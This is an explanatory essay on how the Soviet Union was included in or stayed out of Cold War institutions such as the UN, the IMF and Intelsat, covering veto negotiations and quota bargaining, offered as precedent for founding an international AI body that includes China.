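# How Cold War institutions included or excluded the Soviet Union at their founding, and what this suggests for an AI body with China

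## What does it mean to include or exclude a rival at a founding?

Between 1944 and 1975, governments founded many of the international institutions that still deal with money, aviation, health, nuclear inspection and space. The United States usually supplied the first draft and much of the funding. Its rival, the Soviet Union, helped write some of the founding treaties but stayed out of several of the bodies they created. It walked out of others and built its own versions of a few. At least one body existed to restrict the Soviet Union. Rules on membership, funding and voting are hard to change after a founding, so a rival's place in the first negotiations can shape an institution for decades.

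In July 2026, 29 countries, including China and Russia, signed an agreement to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai (Xinhua, *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization*, 2026). In November, the UN Secretary-General urged all member states to develop a common framework for AI risks within a year (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). These events have made the question of including a rival current again. Anyone proposing an AI body that includes both the United States and China has few precedents for founding an institution with a rival, and the Soviet cases are the fullest set.

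### The Cold War in outline

The Cold War was the contest between the United States and the Soviet Union, each with its allies, from about 1947 to 1991. The two never went to war with each other directly. After Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941, they had fought on the same side, along with Britain, and the three had planned the postwar order during the war. Delegates met on monetary affairs at Bretton Woods, New Hampshire, in July 1944 and on civil aviation in Chicago that November. They signed the Charter of the United Nations in San Francisco in June 1945.

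The partnership broke down in 1946 and 1947 over Soviet control of Eastern Europe, how to run occupied Germany, and the atomic bomb, which only the United States then had. In March 1947 President Harry Truman asked Congress for money to support Greece and Turkey against communist pressure. In June Secretary of State George Marshall offered American aid for Europe's recovery, which became the Marshall Plan. Communists took power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948, and Soviet forces blockaded West Berlin from June 1948 to May 1949. The Western allies formed NATO in April 1949, the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August, and war broke out in Korea in June 1950.

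Joseph Stalin died in March 1953, and the Korean armistice followed in July. His successors, of whom Nikita Khrushchev soon became the strongest, took an interest in international bodies that Stalin had shunned or quit. The thaw was uneven. Soviet troops crushed an uprising in Hungary in 1956, East Germany put up the Berlin Wall in August 1961, and in October 1962 Soviet missiles in Cuba brought the United States and the Soviet Union closer to nuclear war than they had ever been. The two countries agreed on a partial ban on nuclear tests in August 1963. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, meant to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, opened for signature in July 1968, seven weeks before Soviet-led armies invaded Czechoslovakia.

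Détente, from the French for a loosening of tension, is the usual name for the easier relations of the 1970s. *Nixon's Foreign Policy*, by the State Department's Office of the Historian, dates its beginning to 1972, when President Richard Nixon visited Beijing in February and signed the first agreements to limit strategic arms in Moscow in May. Its high point in Europe was a conference of 35 states that opened in Helsinki on 3 July 1973 and ended there on 1 August 1975 with *The Final Act of the Conference on Security and Cooperation in Europe* (1975). The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 ended what remained of détente. Relations stayed bad until the mid-1980s, and the Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991.

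### Signing, ratifying, acceding

A state can attend a founding conference, negotiate the treaty and sign it without becoming a member. If the treaty requires ratification, signing authenticates the text and shows that the government is willing to continue the process. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms* notes that signing also creates a duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose in the meantime. The state consents to be bound only when it ratifies. The interval gives the government time to win approval at home and pass any laws the treaty requires, or to change its mind.

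A state that did not sign a treaty may still join by accession, which the United Nations Treaty Collection's *Treaty Reference Guide* defines as accepting the offer to join a treaty that other states have already negotiated and signed. Accession has the same legal effect as ratification, but the two can differ greatly in political terms because the acceding state accepts a text that others wrote, along with any conditions it sets for latecomers.

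Under the articles of the International Monetary Fund (1945), drafted at Bretton Woods, a country's terms of entry depended on when it joined. Countries represented at the conference that accepted by the end of 1945 became original members, with quotas (their financial stakes in the Fund) already fixed in a schedule to the treaty. Other countries could join only at times and on terms set by the Fund, which would also determine their quotas. Soviet diplomats noticed a similar provision twenty years later, when American officials in Geneva showed them the plan for Intelsat, an international consortium for communications satellites. The American embassy's report of June 1964, published by the Office of the Historian as *Telegram From the Embassy in Switzerland to the Department of State*, records the Soviet objection that after six months the organization could set the terms for additional countries,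 and might set onerous ones for states that could not yet afford to take part. The Americans answered that imposing such onerous terms would breach both the planned agreements and US law.

### Where a rival can stand

"In" and "out" are too coarse for what the Soviet Union did. Its dealings with the institutions of the period fall into seven positions.

| Position | What it means | Soviet example |
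|---|---|---|
| Co-founder | The rival helps to write the rules and belongs from the start | United Nations, 1945 |
| Drafter that does not ratify | The rival negotiates the text but never accepts membership | International Monetary Fund, 1944–45 |
| Invited state that declines | The rival receives an offer and turns it down | Intelsat, 1964 |
| Absentee that joins later | The rival misses the founding and accedes years afterwards | International Civil Aviation Organization, 1970 |
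| Member that leaves and returns | The rival walks out, then resumes its place | World Health Organization, from 1949 |
| Builder of a parallel body | The rival sets up its own institution for the same work | Intersputnik, a satellite organization, 1971 |
| Target | Other states organize in order to restrict the rival | COCOM, the Western committee on export controls |

The positions describe a state's conduct at a given time, so one state can take several of them in turn toward the same institution. The clearest example is the Soviet Union's conduct toward Intelsat. Moscow declined to join in 1964, and by April 1967 it was showing its allies a draft for Intersputnik. Yet by 1972 CIA analysts thought that Soviet officials wanted a working relationship with Intelsat, short of membership (*Intersputnik*, 1972, a secret memorandum later declassified in part).

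Rivals can also co-found an institution to different degrees. In the strongest form, co-drafting, the rivals agree on a text between themselves before or while other states negotiate it, as the Americans and Soviets did with the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In the weakest form, a rival has a seat at a large conference and wins a few amendments. The alternative to co-founding is a founding club, in which a limited group of like-minded states sets up the institution and perhaps admits others later.

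### Why "excluded" is often the wrong word

In several of the best-known cases, the Soviet Union had a chance to join a Western-built institution, and the final decision to stay out was Moscow's. Soviet experts worked on the joint statement that prepared the ground for the Bretton Woods conference, and a Soviet delegation attended. Washington invited Moscow to the Chicago aviation conference; the Soviet government accepted, then pulled out days before the opening. Foreign Minister Vyacheslav Molotov came to Paris in the summer of 1947 for the first talks on the Marshall Plan and left within a week. Moscow received an offer to join Intelsat in 1964 and did not take it up.

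But an invitation may be worth very little. According to the CIA memorandum, the Soviet Union would have had 0.5 percent of the votes in Intelsat if it had joined when invited, against 61 percent for the United States. The American delegation in Geneva had frankly told the Soviets that the country that pioneered the technology would inevitably have the main influence in the early years. Historians still argue over whether Washington wanted Moscow to join the Marshall Plan at all. An offer that its makers expect the other side to refuse falls somewhere between inclusion and exclusion, and either label hides the terms, which are what matter.

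Some Cold War institutions did exclude rivals in the strict sense. COCOM existed to limit Soviet access to Western technology, so it never had a place for the Soviet Union. Intelsat required its members to belong to the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency that coordinates radio frequencies, at a time when East Germany, North Vietnam, North Korea and the People's Republic of China did not. Moscow complained that the rule was designed to keep such countries out. Whatever the motive, Intelsat excluded Beijing in 1964 much more clearly than it excluded Moscow.

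### Votes, vetoes and weights

A government weighing an invitation will look closely at the voting rules, because they determine what it could block and what others could impose on it. Under the simplest rule, each state has one vote and a majority decides. The Soviet bloc (the Soviet Union and its communist allies, mostly in Eastern Europe) was a small minority in the early postwar bodies, so it could expect to lose most votes that divided East from West.

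A veto removes that danger for whoever holds it. The best-known example is in the UN Security Council, which now has fifteen members. The United Nations' *Voting System* explains that, under Article 27 of the Charter, a procedural decision needs nine votes from any members. Every other decision also needs nine votes, but fails if one of the five permanent members (China, France, the Soviet Union and now Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States) votes against it. One permanent member can therefore block a resolution that the other fourteen members support. The ten other members have no veto. A permanent member that dislikes a resolution but does not want to block it can abstain, and the resolution can still pass with nine votes.

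Consensus gives every member the power to block a decision. The Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe's *Final Recommendation of the Helsinki Consultations* (1973), which set the conference's rules, defines consensus as the absence of any objection that a representative puts forward as an obstacle to the decision. Nobody has to vote in favour, and a delegation can complain and put a reservation on record without blocking the decision. The Soviet Union bore 8.8 percent of the conference's costs and San Marino 0.2 percent, but either could block a decision.

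Weighted voting ties votes to money, investment or use. Under the International Monetary Fund's original rules, each member had 250 votes plus one for every $100,000 of its quota. A country with a quota of $50 million had 750 votes, and one with a quota of $1 billion had 10,250. A member with enough votes can have a veto even if the treaty doesn't explicitly grant one. If a decision needs a share *m* of the votes, any member with more than 1 − *m* can block it alone. The Fund's articles required four-fifths of the total voting power for any change in quotas, so a single member with more than one-fifth could block the change.

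None of these rules fully describes who holds power. Intersputnik gave each state one vote, a deliberate contrast with Intelsat. CIA analysts expected the Soviet Union to make Intersputnik's main decisions anyway, because no other member could build or launch the satellites.

### What counts as lasting

Whether a founding arrangement worked depends on the standard used. The standard here is durability, measured by whether the institution survives, whether the rival stays in it, and whether the work continues when relations are bad.

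An invented example shows that keeping a rival as a member is different from keeping an institution working. Two hostile coastal states, Norland and Sudland, join eight neighbours in founding a commission that pools readings from seabed sensors to warn of tsunamis. Ten years later, the two break off relations over an island. Both remain members, pay their dues and send delegates to the annual meeting, but Sudland stops transmitting its readings, Norland retaliates by doing the same, and the others soon stop too. The commission still exists with both rivals in it, but it no longer warns anybody. If Sudland had instead resigned in protest while its technicians kept exchanging readings with the other members, because both sides needed the data, the commission would have lost a member but continued to issue warnings.

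More than a third of the intergovernmental organizations that states have created since 1815 no longer exist, but whether an organization survives is a poor guide to how it copes with a rival. In *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?*, the political scientists von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024) doubt that withdrawals generally kill organizations, because no one member is usually critical and the remaining states may unite. *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?*, a conference paper that uses data on withdrawals from 1815 to 2014, finds that the risk of death rises with the share of members that leave, while single departures generally make no difference. Organizations tend to survive when the dominant power in their region leaves, and many such states come back, often after reforms.

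These are averages over two centuries of very different organizations, and a link between a great power's exit and an institution's survival does not mean that the exit helped. Data on withdrawals also leave out rivals that never joined, as with the Soviet Union in the International Monetary Fund and Intelsat. Judging the Cold War cases therefore depends more on the second and third measures. The third is the hardest to apply, because meetings and budgets are easier to count than useful work.

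An institution's early record also depends on when it was founded. US-Soviet relations were at their worst from about 1947 to 1953, again around Berlin and Cuba from 1958 to 1962, and from the end of 1979 into the mid-1980s. An institution founded during a thaw could run smoothly for years without anyone learning whether it could survive worse relations. The United Nations, whose Charter came into force in October 1945, had less than two years before the first of these periods began.

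## What did Soviet membership cost the United Nations?

Soviet diplomats helped write the UN Charter and secured a veto in the Security Council. Negotiating records show that the American, British and Soviet governments all wanted a veto but disagreed about how far it should reach. The records therefore support only part of the familiar account, in which the United States and Britain conceded the veto to bring the Soviet Union in, and it paralysed the Council for forty years.

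### From the League to Yalta

The Soviet Union had already belonged to the League of Nations and lost its place. The League was founded after the First World War, while British and French troops were fighting the Bolsheviks in Russia's civil war, and Lenin remained hostile to it until his death. Soviet policy changed after Japan invaded Manchuria and Hitler took power, and the Soviet Union joined in September 1934 with a permanent seat on the League's Council. *A League of Their Own*, by the historian Geoffrey Roberts, describes a government that took its membership seriously. Moscow even proposed mandatory sanctions against aggressors on a three-quarters vote of the Council, which would have breached the League's unanimity rule.

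The League of Nations expelled the Soviet Union in December 1939, after it invaded Finland. It was the only state the League ever expelled for aggression. The Soviet Union had a permanent seat on the League's Council but could not veto its own expulsion, because the Covenant required only the votes of all the other Council members.

The question of whether a great power may vote on a dispute it is involved in came up again in August 1944, when American, British and Soviet delegations met at Dumbarton Oaks in Washington to plan the League's successor. Edward Stettinius, who led the American delegation, described the deadlock in his *Memorandum by the Under Secretary of State (Stettinius) to President Roosevelt* (1944). The British held that no party to a dispute should vote on it, and the Americans had come to a similar view. The Soviets wanted a veto on all non-procedural decisions, including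 whether the Council could consider a dispute at all.

Roosevelt tried to charm the Soviet ambassador, Andrei Gromyko, into accepting that a great power should not vote on a dispute to which it was a party. According to *Extracts From the Personal Diary of the Under Secretary of State (Stettinius)* (1944), he received Gromyko in his bedroom and explained that American husbands and wives in trouble may state their case but never vote on it. In *Marshal Stalin to President Roosevelt* (1944), Stalin still insisted on unanimity, even in matters that directly concerned one of the great powers, and complained of "certain absurd prejudices" against his country. American officials had meanwhile drafted a compromise, but Roosevelt and Churchill, then meeting in Quebec, declined to approve it, and the Dumbarton Oaks conference closed without settling the voting question.

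Roosevelt proposed a compromise to Stalin in December 1944. Stalin rejected it, then accepted it at the Yalta summit in February 1945. Under the Yalta formula, a great power can veto any use of sanctions or force, even against itself, but must abstain when the Council votes on the peaceful settlement of a dispute to which it is a party. In *Malta & Crimea Conferences (ARGONAUT)* (1945), which consists of American minutes, Churchill used Hong Kong as an example. If China demanded the colony back, Britain could not vote on how the Council should try to settle the dispute, but it could veto any action to make Britain comply. Stalin objected that China would want a decision and not just a hearing. He also said that his colleagues could not forget December 1939, when the League of Nations expelled the Soviet Union. When Churchill assured him that the new rules made such an expulsion impossible,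 Stalin replied that he was thinking of how the League had mobilized opinion against one country.

### Seats for the republics

Molotov announced the Soviet acceptance the next day and, in the same statement, asked for extra seats. At Dumbarton Oaks, Gromyko had remarked almost in passing that all sixteen of the Soviet Union's constituent republics should be members. *The Creation of the United Nations Organization* (Dolff 2010), a study based on Soviet archives, explains that the idea appealed to the outnumbered Soviet Union because it would have brought sixteen more votes in the General Assembly, along with places on committees and turns in debate. Roosevelt responded, "My God". The Americans thought the request so explosive that they called it the "X-matter", and Stettinius kept the minutes on it in his safe.

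The legal basis was a constitutional amendment of February 1944 that gave each Soviet republic the right to conduct foreign relations. A journalist who visited Georgia's new foreign ministry in 1946 found that it had three or four rooms and that its officials did not take it seriously. But Britain was badly placed to object, since it still ruled India, which was also to be a founding member.

At Yalta, according to the minutes for 7 February in *Malta & Crimea Conferences (ARGONAUT)*, Molotov cut the Soviet request for extra seats to three republics, or at least two. The protocol, reproduced in The National Archives' *Yalta Conference*, committed the United States and Britain to support seats for Ukraine and Belorussia. With its own seat, the Soviet Union therefore had three votes among the 51 founding members. Stalin also offered to support extra votes for the United States, which did not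 take up the offer.

Some historians think Stalin conceded on the veto in exchange for these seats. Roberts thinks it more likely that he wanted to satisfy his allies and preserve great-power unity. The timing fits a trade, although Molotov did not make one point conditional on the other. Either way, the seats did the organization little harm. The United States and its friends could usually get forty votes in the early Assembly, so two more votes against them seldom mattered.

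### What a permanent member can block

At the founding conference in San Francisco, the Soviets reopened the question of whether a veto could prevent the Council from even discussing a dispute. *Memorandum by Mr. Robert W. Hartley of the United States Delegation* records a conversation on 4 June 1945 in which Gromyko argued that a first discussion might start a chain of events leading to enforcement and even war. Leo Pasvolsky, an American drafter, asked how a government could refuse to discuss a situation before it knew what the situation was. Another Soviet delegate pointed out that the American position was odd because it let one member veto a motion to stop a debate but not the start of the debate. Stalin gave way within days, after President Truman's envoy Harry Hopkins raised the matter with him in Moscow.

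Article 27 of the Charter contains the result. The original Council had eleven members and needed seven votes for a decision; the present figures date from an amendment that took effect in 1965. The veto covers everything except procedure, so a permanent member can block:

- sanctions, the use of force, and a finding that a threat to peace exists;
- recommendations for settling a dispute to which it is not a party;
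- the admission, suspension or expulsion of a member state, and the choice of a Secretary-General.

Under a separate article, it can also stop any amendment to the Charter by refusing to ratify it.

A permanent member cannot keep an item off the agenda if enough members want it there, stop a complainant from speaking, or prevent the Council from calling the General Assembly into emergency session. It must abstain on recommendations for peacefully settling a dispute to which it is a party, though members have mostly ignored this duty since 1960. The Charter's wording seems to require yes votes from all five permanent members, so their freedom to abstain without blocking a decision rests on practice. At San Francisco, the great powers declared that they could also veto the decision on whether a question was procedural. This loophole meant a permanent member could use one veto to classify a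 proposal as substantive and a second to defeat it.

### Was the veto the price of Soviet membership?

Moscow bargained as if the veto was a condition of its membership. Stettinius told Gromyko that failure to agree on voting might endanger the whole project, but reported in a *Memorandum by the Under Secretary of State (Stettinius)* (1944) that Gromyko held his position "rather unyieldingly". Australia's envoy in Washington, Owen Dixon, wrote in *Dixon to Evatt* (1944) that he thought it better to accept the Soviet demand than to let the talks end without agreement. Without a Soviet veto over enforcement, the capitalist majority could have turned the new organization against Moscow, as the League had done, and this time could have used force, so it is hard to believe that Stalin would have joined.

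But nobody offered him such terms, because the Americans and British would not have accepted them either. Secretary of State Cordell Hull told senators in 1944 that the United States would not stay in the organization for a day without a veto of its own. The Senate had kept the country out of the League, and the administration did not intend to ask senators to let other governments send Americans to war. At Yalta, Stettinius presented "unqualified unanimity" on enforcement as an American proposal, and Churchill welcomed it as protection for the British Empire. At San Francisco, Australia proposed an amendment to remove the veto from peaceful settlement. The great powers jointly opposed it, and it failed by 20 votes to 10, with 15 abstentions.

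The veto over enforcement was therefore a condition of American membership at least as much as of Soviet membership. Moscow alone insisted on a veto over discussion and over the peaceful settlement of its own disputes, and it gave up both. It is therefore also doubtful that the Soviets would have refused to join over those two points. According to a Roosevelt memorandum in *Québec Conference 1944 (OCTAGON)*, Churchill feared in September 1944 that the Russians would resent a defeat on voting and retaliate on some other issue, but he did not predict that they would stay away. Dolff argues that Stalin valued the organization as a guarantee against Germany and as recognition of the Soviet Union's rank.

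### Vetoes and blocked applicants

The Soviet Union used the veto far more than any other member in the early years. SCProcedure's *Overview of vetoes cast from 1946 to present* (2026) counts 114 Soviet vetoes. About 75 came before the end of 1955, about 25 in the next ten years, and about a dozen between 1966 and the Soviet collapse in 1991. The United States cast its first veto in March 1970.

These figures exaggerate the difference in behaviour. The UK government's *Vetoed draft resolutions in the UN Security Council* (2015) explains that a negative vote counts as a veto only if the proposal had enough support to pass. In the early Council, the United States and its friends could usually deny a Soviet proposal the seven votes it needed, so they defeated it without any of their votes counting as a veto.

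Both sides used their votes to keep out new members. A state can join the UN only if the Security Council recommends it and two-thirds of the General Assembly agree. The Western majority withheld its votes from communist applicants such as Albania and Bulgaria, and the Soviet Union vetoed applicants friendly to the West. Of the 114 Soviet vetoes, 51 blocked membership applications, many of them repeat attempts by the same countries. Ireland and Portugal applied in 1946 and waited nine years to be admitted. No state joined between September 1950 and December 1955.

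A package deal ended the deadlock over new members, even though the International Court of Justice had advised in 1948 that a member could not make its vote for one applicant depend on the admission of others. The plan covered eighteen states. On 13 December 1955 the Chinese Nationalist government, which still held China's seat from Taiwan, vetoed Mongolia, and the Soviet Union retaliated by vetoing the non-communist candidates. The next day the Soviet Union offered to drop Mongolia if Japan also waited, and the UN admitted the other sixteen, four of them communist, raising its membership from 60 to 76. Japan followed in 1956 and Mongolia in 1961, so most of these vetoes delayed applicants rather than excluding them permanently. South Korea waited far longer, until 1991, when it joined together with North Korea.

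### Korea and Uniting for Peace

In January 1950 the Soviet delegate, Jacob Malik, walked out of the Council because it would not give China's seat to the communists, who had won the Chinese civil war three months earlier. He was still away when North Korea invaded the South on 25 June. The Council called that day for the North to withdraw. On 27 June it recommended that members help South Korea to repel the attack, and on 7 July it asked them to put their forces under American command. A Soviet veto could have stopped each resolution. Moscow called them illegal because a permanent member had not concurred, but the Council treated absence as abstention.

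Truman had ordered American aircraft and ships into action before the vote of 27 June, so the United States would probably have fought without the UN. By boycotting the Security Council, Moscow lost the chance to deny the intervention international authority. Malik returned on 1 August, when his turn came to preside, and then vetoed further Western draft resolutions on the war.

The United States responded by moving the argument to the Assembly. On 3 November 1950 the Assembly adopted the Uniting for Peace resolution by 52 votes to 5, with 2 abstentions. The resolution lets the Assembly take up a matter at once if disagreement among the permanent members stops the Council from acting against a threat to peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. Seven members of the Council (now nine) or a majority of all member states can call an emergency session within 24 hours. The Assembly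 may then recommend collective measures, including armed force in the case of a breach of the peace or an act of aggression, but it cannot order them.

For Moscow this undid part of the original bargain. At Dumbarton Oaks its delegates had tried to limit the Assembly to discussion because they expected a hostile majority there. In February 1951 that majority declared communist China an aggressor in Korea, and in May it recommended an embargo on arms and strategic goods. The Soviet Union protested but remained a member. The Assembly held its first emergency session in 1956 over Suez, after Britain and France, rather than the Soviet Union, had vetoed resolutions on the crisis. Days later another session condemned the Soviet intervention in Hungary, but this had no effect on the Soviet troops there.

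### The rivals in one forum

Roberts concludes that the veto kept the Soviet Union from leaving the UN. Soviet conduct fits this conclusion. In 1949 Moscow walked out of the World Health Organization, where it had no veto, but after 1950 it never again tried a long boycott of the Security Council. It had learned from Korea that its delegate had to be present to use the veto. The veto also meant that the UN could not expel the Soviet Union as the League of Nations had in 1939, since the Council must recommend any expulsion.

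Having both rivals in the UN had practical uses. In October 1948 the Soviet Union vetoed a resolution on its blockade of Berlin. The following February an American delegate, Philip Jessup, approached the Soviet delegate, Malik, in the delegates' lounge, and their private talks led to the end of the blockade in May. In July 1960, two months after the Soviets had shot down an American spy plane, both countries voted to send UN troops to the Congo. By September they were at odds over the operation, and the General Assembly took the matter over under Uniting for Peace.

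The UN survived and the Soviet Union remained a member, but much of the work the founders had intended stopped. Before 1990 the Security Council imposed mandatory sanctions on only two targets, Rhodesia and South Africa. The Charter also envisaged agreements by which members would place armed forces at the Council's disposal, but governments never concluded any and, according to Dolff, did not discuss them after 1947. Leaving the Soviet Union out would have removed its vetoes, but it would not have given the Council any means of forcing a nuclear power out of Budapest. The loss was greater in conflicts elsewhere, where the United States and the Soviet Union might have imposed a settlement together but instead backed opposite sides. That rivalry would have existed under any voting rule, which may be why the American attempt to remove the veto from atomic control, in the Baruch Plan of 1946,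 failed. It may also explain why the European security talks of the 1970s gave every state the power to block decisions.

The use of the veto has since spread well beyond Moscow. SCProcedure gives these totals up to 7 April 2026:

| Permanent member | On admissions | On peace and security | Total | Since 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, then Russia | 51 | 105 | 156 | 42 |
| United States | 7 | 87 | 94 | 27 |
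| United Kingdom | 0 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| China | 2 | 20 | 22 | 19 |
| France | 0 | 18 | 18 | 0 |

The United States cast 67 vetoes in the 1970s and 1980s, several times as many as the Soviet Union, because decolonization had filled the UN with states that often voted against the United States. It cast two vetoes in 2025, in June and September, each against a draft on the Middle East that all fourteen other Security Council members supported, according to SCProcedure's *Vetoes of draft resolutions and proposed amendments* (2025). Between September 2025 and April 2026, Russia and China each cast one veto, against the same proposal.

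When Russia vetoed a resolution on its invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the Security Council used the 1950 procedure to call an emergency session of the General Assembly. Russia voted against the call but could not veto it. The Assembly condemned the invasion by 141 votes to 5, but the war continued. That April, the Assembly decided to meet within ten working days of any future veto to debate the matter, but these debates do not oblige any permanent member to change its vote.

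## Why did Moscow refuse to join the Bretton Woods institutions?

The Soviet Union entered the United Nations with a veto over the organization's most important decisions. The International Monetary Fund and the World Bank offered it a large stake but no general veto, and required gold and economic data in return. Soviet delegates helped draft both founding treaties in 1944, and Soviet experts recommended joining, but the government declined in December 1945. Russian archives suggest that it was putting off the decision in the hope of better terms.

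### What members had to accept

The founders wanted to avoid repeating the 1930s, when governments devalued their currencies and restricted payments to protect their own industries. Each member of the Fund would declare a fixed value for its currency in gold or dollars. A member that temporarily ran short of foreign currency could draw on the Fund instead of devaluing. The Bank would make and guarantee loans to rebuild war-torn countries and develop poor ones (TLS, *How the Soviets saved capitalism*, 2013). Only members of the Fund could join the Bank.

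A country's quota determined most of its votes, what it paid into the Fund and how much it could draw. Under the Fund's articles, a member paid part of its quota in gold, either 25 percent of the quota or 10 percent of its official gold and dollar holdings, whichever was smaller, and the rest in its own currency. It had to report its gold holdings, gold production, foreign trade, national income and prices. It could change its exchange rate only to correct a serious imbalance, and only after consulting the Fund, which could object to any large change.

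These rules suited the Soviet economy poorly. The state set prices and monopolized foreign trade, so the ruble's official value had little effect on what the country bought and sold abroad. Moscow also kept its gold reserves secret. Harry Dexter White, the US Treasury official who designed the Fund, wanted the Soviet Union in it anyway. The IMF's *Becoming a Universal Institution* opens with a passage from his 1942 plan in which he called excluding Russia "an egregious error" and opposed any restriction based on a country's economic system. According to The Nation's *Dirtying White*, he considered relations with Moscow far more important than those with Britain.

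### Bargaining over quotas and gold

American and Soviet experts discussed the plan from January to May 1944. The fullest account of Moscow's side is by the historian Kristina Minkova, who worked in Russian archives. Her *«Советская делегация считает целесообразным вступление Советского Союза в состав членов Фонда»* ("The Soviet delegation considers it advisable for the Soviet Union to join the Fund", 2017) describes the instructions that the finance commissariat and the State Bank drew up in February. The negotiators were to seek the largest possible quota for the smallest possible payment, and to insist that each country agree with the Fund on what data it would supply, which would let Moscow report less gold than it had.

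The Americans rejected almost every Soviet amendment in March but offered concessions on most of them. For instance, they offered to let Moscow set the ruble's value itself and to cut the gold payment of occupied countries by a quarter, rather than the half the Soviets had requested. The Soviet experts concluded that membership would bring no significant economic gain. They thought its value would be mainly political, giving Moscow influence abroad and a say in settling international financial questions.

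Moscow's support for the plan in April was also a political favour. In *The Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Harriman) to the Secretary of State*, Harriman reported that Molotov admitted most Soviet experts objected to parts of the plan and his government had not finished studying it. But Molotov said he would tell the experts to associate themselves with the plan if Washington needed Soviet support to make an impression abroad. The joint statement then appeared in Moscow, Washington and London.

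Much of the later bargaining concerned the Soviet quota. The Americans first suggested about $760 million, according to *Bretton-Woods Conference* (Klyausova 2016), a master's thesis that uses Russian and Western sources. White admitted that his staff lacked the statistics to judge Soviet economic strength and promised to support an increase. At a preparatory meeting in Atlantic City in June, the Soviets also objected to tying votes to quotas.

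The conference met at Bretton Woods from 1 to 22 July. Mikhail Stepanov, a deputy commissar for foreign trade, led the Soviet delegation. Conway's *How Russia bossed the room at Bretton Woods* calls the delegation enormous, with many technicians who spoke hardly any English. The delegation secured a Fund quota of $1.2 billion, the third largest after those of the United States ($2.75 billion) and Britain ($1.3 billion). This quota entitled Moscow to appoint its own executive director.

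The Bank created the opposite incentive, because a larger subscription there meant a larger liability but no right to borrow more. Several governments therefore tried to pay less. In Treasury Secretary Henry Morgenthau's diaries, available on the Federal Reserve's digital archive FRASER, the American delegates tally the shortfall and discuss who might cover it. Greece, for example, wanted to subscribe $25 million against a quota of $40 million. On the last day of the conference, Morgenthau announced that the Soviet Union had raised its subscription to $1.2 billion, according to a press report in Papers Past's *World Bank* records. The increase pleased the Americans, and Moscow would owe nothing until it ratified the agreement.

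| Issue | Soviet aim in early 1944 | Outcome at Bretton Woods |
|---|---|---|
| Quota | As large as possible | $1.2 billion, up from a provisional $760 million |
| Gold payment | Half off for countries that had suffered occupation | No discount |
| Newly mined gold | No duty to sell any of it to the Fund | Moscow dropped the demand |
| Value of the ruble | No need for the Fund's agreement | A member may change its rate freely if this does not affect other members' transactions |
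| Economic data | Only what each country agrees to supply | A fixed list that includes gold production and national income |
| Storage of the Fund's gold | Some of it in Moscow | The five members with the largest quotas each choose a depository |

American historians have usually written that the United States made the concessions, but Minkova argues that the Soviet delegation made most of them. Both are partly right, since the Americans conceded on the quota and the ruble, and the Soviets conceded on gold. The Cato Institute's *Bretton Woods Transcripts Discovered* reports that the conference also voted down other countries' requests for smaller gold payments, so Moscow was not singled out.

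The quota would have given the Soviet Union 12,250 of about 99,000 votes, or 12 percent, against 28 percent for the United States. Washington could therefore block a change in quotas by itself, but Moscow could not. The articles did give Moscow one veto, which was valuable to it as a large gold producer. A uniform change in the value of all currencies, which amounts to a change in the price of gold, needed the consent of every member with at least a tenth of total quotas, and the Soviet share was 13.6 percent.

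### The decision of December 1945

Soviet officials discussed membership throughout 1945, and the deadline to join as an original member was 31 December. In March the government set up a commission to prepare a recommendation. On 27 November the commission recommended joining before the deadline, because the Fund would decide the terms for latecomers. A draft Politburo resolution on joining both institutions survives in the foreign ministry's archive.

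Harriman pressed for an answer on 20 December, and the next day Molotov received another report from his staff in favour of joining. They argued that other governments would take membership as proof that Moscow wanted to cooperate, and that a refusal would help the "reactionary elements" in American and British finance who opposed cooperation (quoted in Minkova, *The Economic Roots of the Cold War*, 2018). On 27 December the United States and enough other countries ratified the articles to bring them into force.

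Two days later Molotov told Harriman that the Soviet government could not sign "at that time" and needed to study the agreements further in light of new postwar economic conditions. *The Soviet Union and the Bretton Woods Conference* (Pechatnov, 2017), which is also based on Russian archives, describes an orderly process in which experts who understood the Fund and the Bank consistently favoured joining both, until the Kremlin overruled them because of its "Cold War calculations".

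Molotov's wording left room for Moscow to change its mind, and both sides acted as though it might. Moscow sent an observer to the first meeting of the Fund's board of governors in March 1946, and the governors kept the original terms open until the end of that year, partly because they expected the Soviet Union to join. Moscow also let Poland and Czechoslovakia become members. Minkova takes this as further evidence that the refusal was provisional, though Czechoslovakia still had a coalition government, so its membership may be weak evidence of what Moscow wanted.

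### Weighing the explanations

No known document records why Stalin decided against joining. Minkova, who found the most direct evidence, warns that staff at the foreign ministry's archive decide which files a researcher may see. The explanations below therefore rest on what Soviet officials wrote before and after the decision.

Secrecy certainly mattered. The economist Kurt Schuler, who has studied the conference transcripts, attributes the refusal partly to Moscow's wish to avoid disclosing data, and the instructions of February 1944 support him. But by that spring Moscow had authorized its experts to offer figures on gold reserves, trade, capital movements and foreign currency, though still not on gold production. The commission knew in 1945 what the Fund would require and still recommended joining. Klyausova found that the experts attached recommendations for the government to carry out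 before entry, so their approval was conditional. The gold and disclosure requirements made membership less attractive, but they had not changed since July 1944 and cannot easily explain a reversal at the end of 1945.

Voting weight may also have mattered, although none of the 1945 Soviet reports that Minkova cites gives it as the reason to stay out. *The Soviet Union, the UN and World Trade* (Jacobson, 1958) observed that Soviet negotiators showed little interest in the broad aims of the Fund and the Bank. They cared about costs, credits, how far the institutions could control the Soviet economy and how far Moscow could control the institutions. They had gained little control over the institutions. A 12 percent vote would have looked worse as relations deteriorated, because the United States and its friends could outvote Moscow on almost everything.

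The best-supported explanation is that Moscow didn't get the American loan it wanted. In January 1945 Molotov asked Washington for a $6 billion credit to buy American industrial equipment. A week later Treasury Secretary Morgenthau proposed to Roosevelt a loan of $10 billion on easier terms, but the State Department was still debating what conditions to attach and how to get a loan through Congress. Minkova goes too far in reading the Treasury proposal as American willingness to give more than Moscow had asked for. In May the United States abruptly cut its wartime Lend-Lease deliveries. US law tied the aid to the fighting, but the Soviets were surprised and angry. By December they still had no loan, while Britain had just negotiated one of $3.75 billion and was accepting the Bretton Woods agreements.

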